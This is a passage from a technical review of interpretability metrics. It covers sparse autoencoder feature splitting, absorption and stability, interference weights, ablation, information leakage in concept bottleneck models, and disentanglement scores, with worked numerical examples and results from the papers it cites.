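Sparse autoencoders can represent one concept with several features even when no two of them are copies. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that mark the first letter of a word in the language model Gemma 2 2B. In one dictionary they found two for the letter L, one active on words with a lowercase "l" and the other on words with a capital. To detect this *feature splitting*, they trained a probe on the best single feature, added the next best, and checked whether accuracy rose by more than a set amount. Adding the second feature clearly raised accuracy for L but barely changed it for N.

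Splitting raises the weight count of "starts with L" from 1 to 2 but does not change the contribution count, because a word begins with either a capital or a lowercase letter. Correlated copies are active together, so they can raise both counts.

Larger dictionaries split more concepts, but the smallest pieces they find aren't necessarily basic units. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the directions in another autoencoder's dictionary and found that many were combinations of simpler ones. In an example cited by Chanin and colleagues, a feature for "Einstein" breaks down into parts that include "German", "physicist" and "starts with E", so the same feature might count as one or as three or more. Leask also found that smaller dictionaries miss information that larger ones contain, so using a small dictionary to get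 a low count doesn't solve the problem. It is sensible to choose a dictionary size that suits the task and report it with the count.

In an example of *feature absorption*, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". Another feature, active on variants of "short", represented the initial S there instead. Its alignment with the "starts with S" direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but its activation on "short" was about five times the main feature's usual value. The two features therefore contribute similar amounts along that direction. A count of only the closely aligned features would include the main feature but omit the one for "short".

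This happens because the autoencoder is trained to use few features at a time. Every occurrence of "short" is also a word beginning with S, so an accurate dictionary would need two active features for it. If the "short" direction includes a component for "starts with S", one feature can reconstruct the word just as well. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four features. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four exactly. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the autoencoder merged them in this way.

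They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. So the settings that make a dictionary look simplest, with few features active at once, also make a concept more likely to depend on many word-specific features with small weights. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* similarly reports that, in some cases, splitting kept the autoencoders from finding the direction that mattered for the computation.

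### Choice of basis

All these counts change when the basis changes, even though the model computes the same values. Suppose a model uses a direction of length one to read "red crown", and we count the coordinates larger than 0.2. If the direction lies along one of the axes, one coordinate is 1 and the rest are 0, so the count is 1. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees in a plane that contains the direction, two coordinates are about 0.71 and the count is 2. If the axes spread the direction evenly over 64 coordinates, each is 1/8, because their squares must add up to 1. The count is then 0, while the participation ratio is 64.

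A sparse autoencoder is supposed to remove this freedom by finding the axes the model uses. If it did, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other autoencoder's dictionary, or set of features, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42 per cent of the features were shared. The figure was 30 per cent in dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Across nine dictionaries for the smaller model, about 35 per cent of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, so being able to explain a feature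 clearly is poor evidence that another run would find it.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the test, with 96 dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This is more encouraging, but the two results are hard to compare. The later study used a different model and smaller dictionaries, and it matched only the directions that the features write, whereas Paulo and Belrose also required a match in the weights that detect the features.

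The training method also affects stability. The table gives some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results. A feature is stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent.

| How the autoencoder limits active features | Sparsity (active features) | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of activations | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
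| Keeps the largest activations | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Keeps the largest activations | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Learns a cutoff for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The most repeatable dictionaries reconstruct the activations least well, so a researcher can't simply choose the most stable method. Longer training helps only up to a point. With ten times the standard amount of data, about 8 per cent of the features were still unstable in the main setup.

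Counting the unstable features overstates their influence. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random groups of features and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions. Deleting unstable features did much less damage than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. The four-to-one ratio roughly offsets how rarely the unstable features are active. A count weighted by influence should therefore vary less between runs than a plain count of features, although the researchers didn't test this directly.

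Gerasimov and colleagues also explain some of the instability. Unstable features rarely reappear individually, but as a group they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. In a synthetic test, the researchers built data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a plane has many equally good sets of axes and each run found a different one. The researchers caution that this may not account for every unstable feature in a real model. Where it does, the plane's dimension, two, is more meaningful than the number of features a particular run placed there. An easier safeguard is to repeat the count on several dictionaries and report the range.

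### Interference

Even with the correct features, some large weights may have no useful function. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) attribute these weights to superposition in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

For example, suppose a network stores five features in two dimensions, with directions 72 degrees apart like the points of a pentagon, and only has to copy each feature to its output. Ideally, each output would have a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0 on the others. But because the features share two dimensions, the effective weight between two features is the cosine of the angle between their directions. Each output therefore has weights of 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Counting the weights with magnitude above 0.2 gives 5 per output, although copying a feature needs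 only 1.

The four extra values are *interference weights*. The network multiplies by them, but they help with nothing. Adding a constant of −0.31 to each output and setting negative results to zero filters out the interference from any single active feature. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature have the value 1, its output is 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31 when it should be 0.

Olah and colleagues trained a version with 100 features in 20 dimensions. There are 10,000 effective weights between those features, but the task needs only 100. They trained a second network from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This suggests distrusting any weight that doesn't reappear in a second network. For a large language model, that requires a second training run and then matching the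 features between the two models.

In that example the useful weights are mostly larger than the rest, so a good threshold would separate them. According to the note, a threshold works less well in real models. In an earlier study of a one-layer language model, a feature for base64 text (data encoded as letters and digits) had useful and interference weights of overlapping sizes. Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a task more complicated than copying. When the sizes overlap, a threshold low enough to keep all the useful weights also keeps some interference weights, and raising it to exclude them removes useful weights too.

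A more principled method is to delete each weight in turn and measure how much the network's error rises. With $n$ features this takes about $n^2$ tests, or 100 trillion for a dictionary of ten million features. The note compares measures that need less computation: the size of the weight, its average effect, its average effect with extra emphasis on large outputs, and how often it has any effect. These looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total error reduction they captured than by how many useful weights they found. This is discouraging for counting, because a count treats every useful weight equally and the minor ones are the hardest to tell from interference.

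Someone who wants to know what a model learned to do should exclude interference weights if possible. But someone studying unusual inputs that make the model fail may need to keep them, since one hypothesis is that interference helps cause such failures.

### Deleting features to check their influence

The most direct way to check a large weight is *ablation*, which means changing a feature's activation, usually to zero, running the rest of the model, and seeing how the output changes. Chanin and colleagues used it to confirm that the feature for "short" had absorbed "starts with S". They asked the model for the word's first letter and measured how far its score for S exceeded the average score for the other letters. Setting the "short" feature to zero had a far larger effect than ablating any other feature. When they first removed the small component of that feature that pointed along "starts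 with S", ablating the rest had no significant effect, which showed that the small component was responsible.

Ablation can also show when weights reliably indicate influence. Farnik and colleagues lowered individual input features by 1 and compared the change in each output feature with the change predicted from the slope. In a very small language model, the prediction was close for 97.5 per cent of 10,000 input-output pairs. Slopes were a good guide to influence in this test, which covered only one layer and used features trained to have sparse connections.

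The result depends on what replaces the original value. Setting "webbed feet" to 0 on a woodpecker photograph does not change the score if the values are raw, but changes it if they are standardised.

The effect of deleting a feature also depends on the layer. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues could measure absorption only up to layer 17, because by then the model has copied the first letter from the word's position to the position where it writes its answer. Deleting the feature at the word's position then has little effect, so a test at a later layer would wrongly suggest that the feature was never important.

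A *backup pathway*, a second route by which the model can produce the same output, causes a similar error. Suppose feature $a$ has the value 1, feature $b$ equals $\max(0, 1-a)$, and the output is $a+b$. Since $b$ is 0, $a$ supplies the whole output. Deleting $a$ raises $b$ to 1, so the output stays at 1 and $a$ appears to have no influence. Deleting $a$ while holding $b$ at 0 reduces the output to 0, which reveals $a$'s contribution. Both results are correct, because $a$ produced the output on this input even though the model could have produced the same output without it.

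Holding other features fixed doesn't help when both routes are already active. If the output is the larger of two features that both equal 1, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so researchers have to delete both to see that they matter. Wong and colleagues' dense scene classifier had this kind of redundancy. Finding such cases requires deleting features in groups, and the number of groups grows quickly. A model with 271 concepts has 36,585 pairs, and a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. Researchers therefore need some idea of which features can replace each other before deleting any.

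## How a few concepts can carry hidden information

A short list of concepts explains a decision only if the concepts' values mean what their names suggest. In most bottleneck models, each value is a real number, such as 0.83 for "red crown", and the final layer uses the exact value. The decimals can hold information about the species that is unrelated to crowns. This is called information leakage, and it can occur in a model with a very low count of large weights.

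### The class in the decimals

Suppose three species all have red crowns, and the model's value $v$ for "red crown" is 0.7 for species A, 0.8 for species B and 0.9 for species C. The final layer below can then identify the species from this concept alone.

| Species | Score | At $v=0.7$ | At $v=0.8$ | At $v=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | $20v-15$ | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | $40v-32$ | −4 | 0 | 4 |

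The correct species has the highest score each time. No species has more than one nonzero weight, and all three values round to 1, so the count is low and the concept predictions look perfect, even though the crown doesn't distinguish the species. The same construction works for 200 species if the values are more finely spaced, but it then needs very large weights, which the elastic-net penalty discourages. Yes-or-no values would prevent it, because five of them have only 32 combinations, too few for 200 species.

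Training can produce such values without anyone intending it. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained models on a task with two yes-or-no concepts, whose answer was yes if at least one concept was present. They trained the concept predictor and the final layer together by minimising $\lambda L_c+L_y$, where $L_c$ penalises wrong concept values and $L_y$ penalises wrong answers. (This $\lambda$ is separate from the penalty strength used to make layers sparse.) At $\lambda=1$, the first concept's values already varied with the answer and with the other concept. At $\lambda=0.01$, their distribution looked more like the answer's than the concept's.

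Concept accuracy doesn't reliably reveal hidden information. On a set of images of three-dimensional shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained one model at $\lambda=0.1$ and another at $\lambda=0.01$. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concept values with the true ones, the first model lost no accuracy, but the second lost 67 percentage points because its final layer relied on decimals that the true values don't have.

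Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested more directly whether the decimals carry information. Their models sorted pictures of fictional robots into two types using a short list of concepts, such as whether a robot has knees. In one version, CLIP, a network that matches images with text, had labelled the twelve concepts automatically. A model built with the LF-CBM method got 71.9 per cent of robots right, but only 53.6 per cent after the researchers corrected all the concepts it was uncertain about. They then rounded the model's own concept values to 0 or 1. This changed none of its answers about the concepts, but accuracy fell by a similar amount.

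Rounding could also lower the accuracy of a model whose concept values carry no hidden information, since 0.55 and 0.95 express different degrees of confidence and both round to 1. But if the decimals expressed only confidence, replacing the predicted values with the true ones should have raised accuracy, and here it lowered it. In a standard bottleneck model with the seven concepts the researchers had used to assign robots to types, using the true values raised accuracy from 84.5 to 92.0 per cent.

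### Random concepts

Even meaningless concepts can pass on what a network has learned. Suppose a network has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and someone defines the "concepts" $c_1=a_1+a_2$ and $c_2=a_1-a_2$. Any weighted sum of the activations is also a weighted sum of these concepts; for example, $3a_1+a_2=2c_1+c_2$. A linear classifier that uses only the concepts can therefore match any linear classifier that uses the activations.

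*VLG-CBM* proves a general version. Take $d$ activations that vary in every direction, and $k$ concepts that are each a weighted sum of them, with weights drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Let $f(a)=w^\top a+b$ be any linear score computed from the activations. If $E(k)$ is the expected squared error of the best linear approximation to that score from the concepts, then

$$E(k)\le\begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert_2^2, & k<d\\[4pt] 0, & k\ge d\end{cases}$$

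Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the activations along any direction, and $\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in the original score.

The proof treats $w$ as a vector in $d$ dimensions. With $k$ random concepts, the final layer can produce any vector in a random $k$-dimensional subspace. On average, this subspace captures a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$ and misses the remaining $1-k/d$. The missing part causes the most error when it lies in the direction where the activations vary most, so the bound includes $\lambda_{\max}$. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the subspace is the whole space and nothing is missing.

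With $d=512$ activations and $k=256$ random concepts, the bound is $0.5\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$. If the activations are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, then $\lambda_{\max}=1$ and the score's variance is $\lVert w\rVert_2^2$, so the random concepts reproduce at least half of that variance on average. For five random concepts, the same bound guarantees only about 1 per cent on average, since $5/512\approx0.01$.

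For real activations the bound may be loose. If their variance is much larger in one direction than in the others, even a constant guess can have an error below the bound. Squared error also differs from accuracy, because a classifier's scores can be inaccurate while the correct class still scores highest. According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, earlier studies found that a dense final layer can preserve the original network's accuracy once there are about half as many concepts as activations.

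### Random concepts with five weights per class

The theorem's $k$ is the number of concepts in the whole bottleneck, and the final layer can use all of them. An NEC of 5 instead limits the final layer to an average of five nonzero weights per class. With 512 random concepts, there are about 290 billion possible sets of five, and training can choose a useful one for each class. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how well random concepts perform at a low NEC.

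*VLG-CBM* measured this by leaving the concept weights random and training only the sparse final layer. The table compares the resulting accuracy, in per cent, with that of LF-CBM, which uses named concepts. The averages cover six NEC values from 5 to 30.

| Images | Network | Random, NEC = 5 | Random, average | LF-CBM, NEC = 5 | LF-CBM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.55 | 77.45 | 84.05 | 85.43 |
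| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.52 | 47.21 | 56.52 | 62.24 |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.04 | 39.63 | 52.88 | 62.24 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.49 | 61.97 | 60.30 | 67.92 |
| CUB | CLIP | 25.37 | 40.13 | 31.35 | 52.70 |
| CUB | ResNet-18 | 68.91 | 73.44 | 53.51 | 69.11 |

These results are the strongest argument for using the count. Random concepts do worse at an NEC of 5 in every row, by 22 points for CLIP on ImageNet. Named concepts also beat random ones by more at the low count in all four CIFAR and ImageNet rows. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they lead by 19 points at an NEC of 5, compared with 6 on average. Accuracy at a low count is therefore a better test of whether a model's concepts are useful than accuracy at a higher one.

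But a low count is not a guarantee. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, random concepts still classify 67.55 per cent of images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In the last row of the table, they reach 68.91 per cent and beat LF-CBM by 15 points. The likely reason is that the underlying network, a ResNet-18, had already learned to distinguish the 200 bird species in CUB, so its activations separate them well, and random mixtures of the activations keep much of that separation. CLIP had no such training, and random concepts built on it reach only 25.37 per cent on CUB.

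The random bottleneck's 25.37 per cent is still much better than LM4CV's 3.63 per cent on the same network. LM4CV uses only five named concepts for all 200 species, while the random bottleneck has 512 available. The number of available concepts can therefore matter more than whether they mean anything.

### When the concept becomes the class

A stronger counterexample comes from how *VLG-CBM* labels its training images. A language model first generates a list of concepts for each species. An object detector then checks for each concept, but only in photographs of species whose list includes it. If "red crown" is listed only for woodpeckers, every photograph of another species gets the label "no red crown", even if the bird has one.

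*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* tested what this does by replacing every concept name with the word "bird" followed by a random dictionary word, as in "bird pizza". The number of concepts and their assignment to species stayed the same. On CUB, the models with random and real names both came close to the original network's accuracy of 76.67 per cent at a contribution count (NCC) of only about 1.5.

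Suppose the concept "bird pizza" is assigned only to woodpeckers. When prompted to find a bird pizza, the detector sometimes draws a box around part of a woodpecker, and that photograph gets a positive label. No photograph of another species can get a positive label. The concept predictor therefore has to give high values to some woodpeckers and low values to every other bird, which is easiest to do by recognising woodpeckers. The concept then identifies the class, so the final layer needs only one large weight to predict it. If two species share a concept, a second concept can separate them, and the count is still only two.

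The low count in this model results from leakage. The final layer looks simple because the concept predictor, which the count leaves out, has already identified the species.

The random baseline in *VLG-CBM* could not have revealed this problem, because the class-based labels never affected its random, untrained concept weights. With ResNet-18 on CUB, the paper's model scores 75.79 per cent at an NEC of 5 and 75.82 per cent on average up to 30. The paper treats this steadiness as a strength, but after the test with random names it looks more like a warning, since a model that needs its concepts would normally lose accuracy when it can use fewer of them.

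The fix was to have the detector look for every concept in every photograph, regardless of class. Accuracy then dropped substantially for both real and random names, and using fewer concepts once again reduced it. With real names the model scored 69.12 per cent at an NCC of 5, slightly ahead of random names. The paper estimates that labelling ImageNet this way would take about 300 days on one graphics processor. Its own method, M-CBM, labels only about 1,000 images per concept, spread across the classes. M-CBM beats random names at NCCs between 3 and 5, but from about 10 upward the two have similar accuracy. The paper concedes that controlling the count doesn't eliminate leakage, because models with random names still do much better than chance.

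A low count limits how many values the final layer can combine for each class. This restricts leakage when each value carries little information about the class beyond what the concept's name implies, because the final layer then has to collect small amounts of hidden information from many concepts. It doesn't restrict leakage when one or a few values are enough to identify the class. This can happen when the labels are tied to classes, when the concepts and the answer are trained together with little weight on the concepts, when the network's activations already separate the classes, or when the task has so few classes that a little extra information is enough. A good check is to repeat the whole procedure, including the labelling, with random names. If accuracy at the same count barely changes, the names explain very little of that accuracy.

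### Scores for leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Write $c_i$ for the true value of concept $i$, $\hat c_i$ for the model's value, $y$ for the correct answer, $I$ for mutual information and $H$ for entropy, which measures uncertainty. Their concepts-task leakage score is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

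In the earlier task, the answer is yes if at least one of two concepts is present. If all four combinations are equally common, the answer has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the true value of the first concept provides 0.31 bits about it. Suppose the model's value for the first concept is 0.9 when that concept is present, 0.4 when only the second is present, and 0.1 when neither is. Rounding this value always gives the correct value of the first concept, but the unrounded value also determines the answer to the task. The leakage score is $(0.81-0.31)/0.81=0.62$.

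The interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison between two concepts:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)}{\sqrt{H(\hat c_i)H(\hat c_j)}}-\frac{I(c_i,c_j)}{\sqrt{H(c_i)H(c_j)}}\right)$$

In the example, the true concepts are independent, so the second term is zero. But a value of 0.4 or 0.1 for the first concept also reveals whether the second concept is present. If the model's values for the second concept are exactly 0 and 1, the score is 0.41.

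Subtracting the true relationship makes sense because an accurate concept should help to predict the answer. Both scores were close to zero, as they should be, for models that pass on only yes-or-no values from a separately trained concept predictor. Across six versions of three synthetic datasets, the accuracy lost when true values replaced predicted ones correlated with CTL at 0.54 to 0.84 and with ICL at 0.48 to 0.86. An earlier score for information shared between concepts correlated with this loss at 0.27 to 0.82, and it was well above zero even for the yes-or-no models.

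Calculating the scores requires true concept labels, which models with automatically generated concepts usually lack. The scores also cover only one or two concepts at a time, so they could miss information spread thinly over hundreds of values. 512 random concepts can preserve a whole classifier this way, even if each one reveals little alone.

Parisini and colleagues also used the scores to look for causes of leakage. When they removed about a third of the concepts, leakage rose in eight of nine comparisons. When they kept a linear final layer for a task that needed a nonlinear one, leakage rose in seven of nine. Using fewer concepts and a linear final layer makes a count easier to report, but each can push missing information into the remaining concept values. This happens when the concept predictor and the final layer train together. If the concept predictor is fixed first, the final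 layer can only use information already in those values.

It also matters whether we count concepts or the numbers that represent them. *Concept embedding models* represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number. If each list has 16 numbers, an explanation with five concepts uses 80 numbers. Parisini and colleagues found substantial leakage in these models at every setting they tried.

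### Checking that the active concepts are true

Leakage scores compare amounts of information. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, ask a simpler question, which is whether the concepts a model uses are present in the image. Their Clarity metric combines three shares:

$$\mathrm{Clarity}=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{S}+\dfrac{1}{P}+\dfrac{1}{A}}$$

Sparsity $S$ is the share of concepts that are inactive on an image, precision $P$ is the share of active concepts that human annotators marked as present, and $A$ is the accuracy of the final answers. The harmonic mean of the three is low if any one of them is low.

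Their models learn which concepts to switch on for each image. Some take concept values from CLIP's similarity between an image and a concept's name, while others use a predictor trained on human labels. The table shows three of the models on CUB, which has 312 concepts here. L1, L0 and Bernoulli are different ways of learning which concepts to switch on.

| Concept values and switches | Active concepts | Precision | Species accuracy | Clarity |
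|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, L1 | 8 | 17.5% | 68.8% | 0.37 |
| CLIP, L0 | 51 | 15.3% | 83.2% | 0.33 |
| Human labels, Bernoulli | 11 | 53.8% | 77.5% | 0.72 |

The first and last models use similar numbers of concepts, but the last model's concepts are three times as likely to be true of the bird. In the first, typically only one or two of the eight active concepts are true. The most accurate model has the lowest precision. Its CLIP values predict a bird's attributes barely better than guessing, with a score of 0.565, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model still uses these values to identify species with 83.2 per cent accuracy, so they must contain useful information that the concept names don't describe.

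Clarity therefore detects a failure that a count misses, but low precision can also result from a poor concept predictor or from errors in CUB's annotations. Leakage can also occur when precision is high. In the example of the three red-crowned species, precision is perfect because the only active concept is always true, but the species can still be identified from the decimals.

Panousis and Marcos also asked 50 people to judge from the active concepts whether a model had classified an image correctly. Average trust in a model correlated with its Clarity at 0.97. Trust correlated with Precision alone at 0.94, so most of the correlation with Clarity may come from showing people concepts that are true.

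### Splitting the bottleneck

Another repair limits which concepts can affect each part of a decision. A model with one large bottleneck may use irrelevant concepts because their values happen to correlate with the answer. For example, it may use "doors" to recognise cats. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) replace the single bottleneck with a tree. They group similar classes using CLIP's representations of the images, then give each branching point its own small set of concepts.

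For birds, the first branching point might use "webbed feet" to separate water birds from land birds, and a later one might use "red crown" to separate woodpeckers from crows. Each branching point assigns a probability to each of its branches. The model multiplies the probabilities along the path to a species, then applies a learned adjustment for that species. If the probabilities on the path to "woodpecker" are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, their product is about 0.68. Only the concepts on the path to a class enter its product, so vehicle concepts on a distant branch have much less influence on the prediction for "cat".

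Wang and Paschke report that these models match the accuracy of ordinary bottleneck models with the same total number of concepts, but gain less from random concepts. The theorem gives some reason to expect the smaller gain. With 20 random concepts at a branching point and 512 activations, the factor $1-k/d$ is 0.96, so the concepts can't reproduce most linear scores well. But a branching point may only need to choose between two groups, which is easier than full classification, and a single value that encodes the group would be enough. Splitting the bottleneck reduces the number of values available at each step, but the final choice between two similar species can still depend on the exact decimal value of a concept.

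## Measuring spread and mixing separately

A count of features per concept measures spread but not whether concepts share features. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed a score for each, and a third for how well the features predict the concepts. They designed the scores for networks that learn to compress images into a few variables without labels, ideally with one variable per concept. The scores require only a set of features and examples with known concept values, so researchers have since applied them to sparse autoencoders.

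### The importance matrix

The method trains a probe to predict each concept from all the features, then records how much each feature matters to each probe. The result is an *importance matrix* $R$, where $R_{jk}$ is the importance of feature $k$ for concept $j$. (Eastwood and Williams put features in the rows. Here the concepts are in the rows, to match $W_c$.)

They fill in the matrix in two ways. In the first, they fit a lasso to standardised features and concepts and take the absolute weights, which gives a table like $W_c$ but without the signs. In the second, they train a random forest, which averages the predictions of a set of decision trees, and measure how often the trees split on each feature.

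Suppose there are $K$ concepts and $L$ features. Dividing each row of $R$ by its total gives shares $p_{jk}$, and dividing each column by its total gives shares $q_{jk}$. The *completeness* of concept $j$ and the *disentanglement* of feature $k$ are

$$C_j=1+\sum_{k=1}^{L}p_{jk}\log_L p_{jk},\qquad D_k=1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}q_{jk}\log_K q_{jk}$$

Each sum is an entropy with its sign reversed, and the base of the logarithm keeps the scores between 0 and 1. Completeness is 1 when a concept depends on a single feature and 0 when it depends equally on all of them. Disentanglement is 1 when only one concept depends on a feature and 0 when all concepts depend on it equally. Overall completeness is the average over concepts. Overall disentanglement weights each feature by its share of the total importance, so unused features don't affect it.

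In the 2018 version, the third score, *informativeness*, is the probes' prediction error, so lower is better. It is needed because an importance matrix can produce good values for the other two scores even when the probes predict badly.

### Two concepts and four features

The table gives the importance matrices of two invented models. In the "separate" model, each concept has two features of its own. In the "shared" model, both concepts depend on the same feature.

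| Model | Concept | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | red crown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate | webbed feet | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared | red crown | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared | webbed feet | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The separate model has a completeness of $1+\log_4 0.5=0.5$ and a disentanglement of 1. The shared model has a completeness of 1 and a disentanglement of $1+\log_2 0.5=0$. The count of features per concept is 2 for the separate model and 1 for the shared one, so the shared model looks ideal by that count. But changing "red crown" in the shared model also disturbs "webbed feet", which doesn't happen in the separate model.

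One feature can hold both concepts without losing any information. Suppose it adds 2 for a red crown and 1 for webbed feet. The values 0, 1, 2 and 3 identify all four combinations, so a decision tree can recover both concepts exactly. The count, completeness and informativeness are all perfect, and only disentanglement shows that the feature mixes the concepts. If the feature added 1 for each concept instead, a value of 1 would not show which concept was present, and informativeness would also fall.

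The average number of concepts per feature is a simple estimate of sharing. It equals the number of nonzero weights divided by the number of features in use, and is 1 for the separate model and 2 for the shared one.

The same division works for the layer between concepts and classes. At an NEC of 5, VLG-CBM models spread their 1,000 nonzero weights for CUB over at least 662 concepts, so each concept is used for at most about 1.5 species on average. M-CBM uses 253 concepts, each for about four species on average. Sharing concepts between species is reassuring, because a concept used for only one species may be that species under another name, like "bird pizza".

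Reading the table in only one direction can also mislead someone naming features. Zhang and colleagues describe three neurons that are active on every tiger, one of which is also active on cars. That neuron should be listed under "tiger", but it would be wrong to label it "tiger".

### Turning the scores back into counts

Completeness contains the same information as the entropy-based count $N_H$, but it uses feature importances instead of contributions. Since $N_H=L^{1-C_j}$, a completeness of 0.5 with four features gives a count of $4^{0.5}=2$.

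The conversion is useful because completeness also depends on how many features are available. A concept that depends equally on ten features has a completeness of 0 if the model has only those ten, and 0.76 if they belong to a dictionary of 16,384. A large dictionary therefore scores higher on completeness than a small layer of neurons, even when the effective number of features is the same. Disentanglement similarly depends on how many concepts the researcher tests. A feature that is equally important to two concepts scores 0 when those are the only two tested, and 0.85 when a hundred are tested.

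A model can have low completeness for a good reason. Eastwood and Williams tested image models on 64-by-64-pixel pictures of a teapot, varying its colour and the angle of view. The horizontal angle, or azimuth, runs around a circle, so 359 degrees is next to 0. A single number has to jump somewhere on the circle, but a sine and a cosine together describe it smoothly. One of their models, InfoGAN, used three variables for azimuth, two of which resembled a sine and a cosine. With the random forest, its completeness was 0.59 for azimuth and 0.94 for elevation, which doesn't wrap around.

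### Problems with entropy

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, argue that entropy penalises nearly clean features too heavily. In their example with 11 concepts, a feature has 80 per cent of its importance on one concept and 2 per cent on each of the other ten. It looks like a good feature for its main concept, but its disentanglement score is only 0.6. If the remaining 20 per cent all went to one other concept, the score would rise to 0.79.

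Which of those features is better depends on the purpose. Someone editing a concept may find ten tiny side effects harmless but a single side effect of 20 per cent serious. Someone trying to list everything a feature does will find two concepts easier than eleven, and entropy suits that purpose better.

According to *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020), several other scores use a normalised gap between the two largest entries in a row or column of the matrix. A plain gap reverses the order in this example, giving 0.78 for the feature with ten small side effects and 0.60 for the feature with a single larger one. But it ignores all entries except the two largest, so a feature that serves two concepts equally and one that serves ten equally both score 0.

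Sepliarskaia and colleagues also give an example where the overall score is too high. One feature has an importance of 1 for its concept, and another has importances of only 0.09 and 0.01 for two concepts. The weak feature has so little weight in the average that overall disentanglement is 0.957, even though the model barely captures the second concept. This objection is weaker because informativeness would show that the probe predicts that concept poorly.

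Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, prove a more extreme version. If a model represents some independent concepts perfectly and omits the rest, completeness and disentanglement both approach 1 as the amount of data grows. No feature has any importance for the omitted concepts, so they drop out of the averages. However, the paper describes its simulation inconsistently, reporting perfect disentanglement with nine of ten concepts missing in one place and a steady decline in another. Either result could occur, depending on how importances are normalised. If each concept's importances must add up to 1, a probe that has learned nothing still distributes a full share of importance among the features, which lowers the scores. Either way, the scores are safe to interpret only when informativeness is high.

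### The choice of probe

Eastwood and Williams compared four ways of compressing the teapot pictures into ten variables. The four were PCA, a linear method; the VAE and β-VAE, networks that compress and rebuild images; and InfoGAN, an image generator. The concepts were azimuth, elevation and the amounts of red, green and blue.

| Model | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Completeness, lasso | Completeness, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
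|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The β-VAE's disentanglement is 0.66 with the lasso and 0.90 with the forest, even though the features are the same. InfoGAN's clear lead over it nearly disappears with the forest. The forest predicts the concepts much more accurately, so its importances are a better guide to what information the features hold. The lasso's importances would be more relevant to a linear readout, such as the final layer of a typical bottleneck model.

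A more powerful probe can also lower the disentanglement score. Joshi and colleagues consider two concepts, one the cube of the other, and a model that gives each concept its own feature. For birds, these might be body length and a volume equal to its cube. A linear regression puts all its weight on the matching feature, so disentanglement is 1. A nonlinear probe can predict either concept from either feature, so it may split the importance between them and give a perfect representation a lower score. A reported score therefore means little unless the report also names the probe.

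### How easy the concepts are to read

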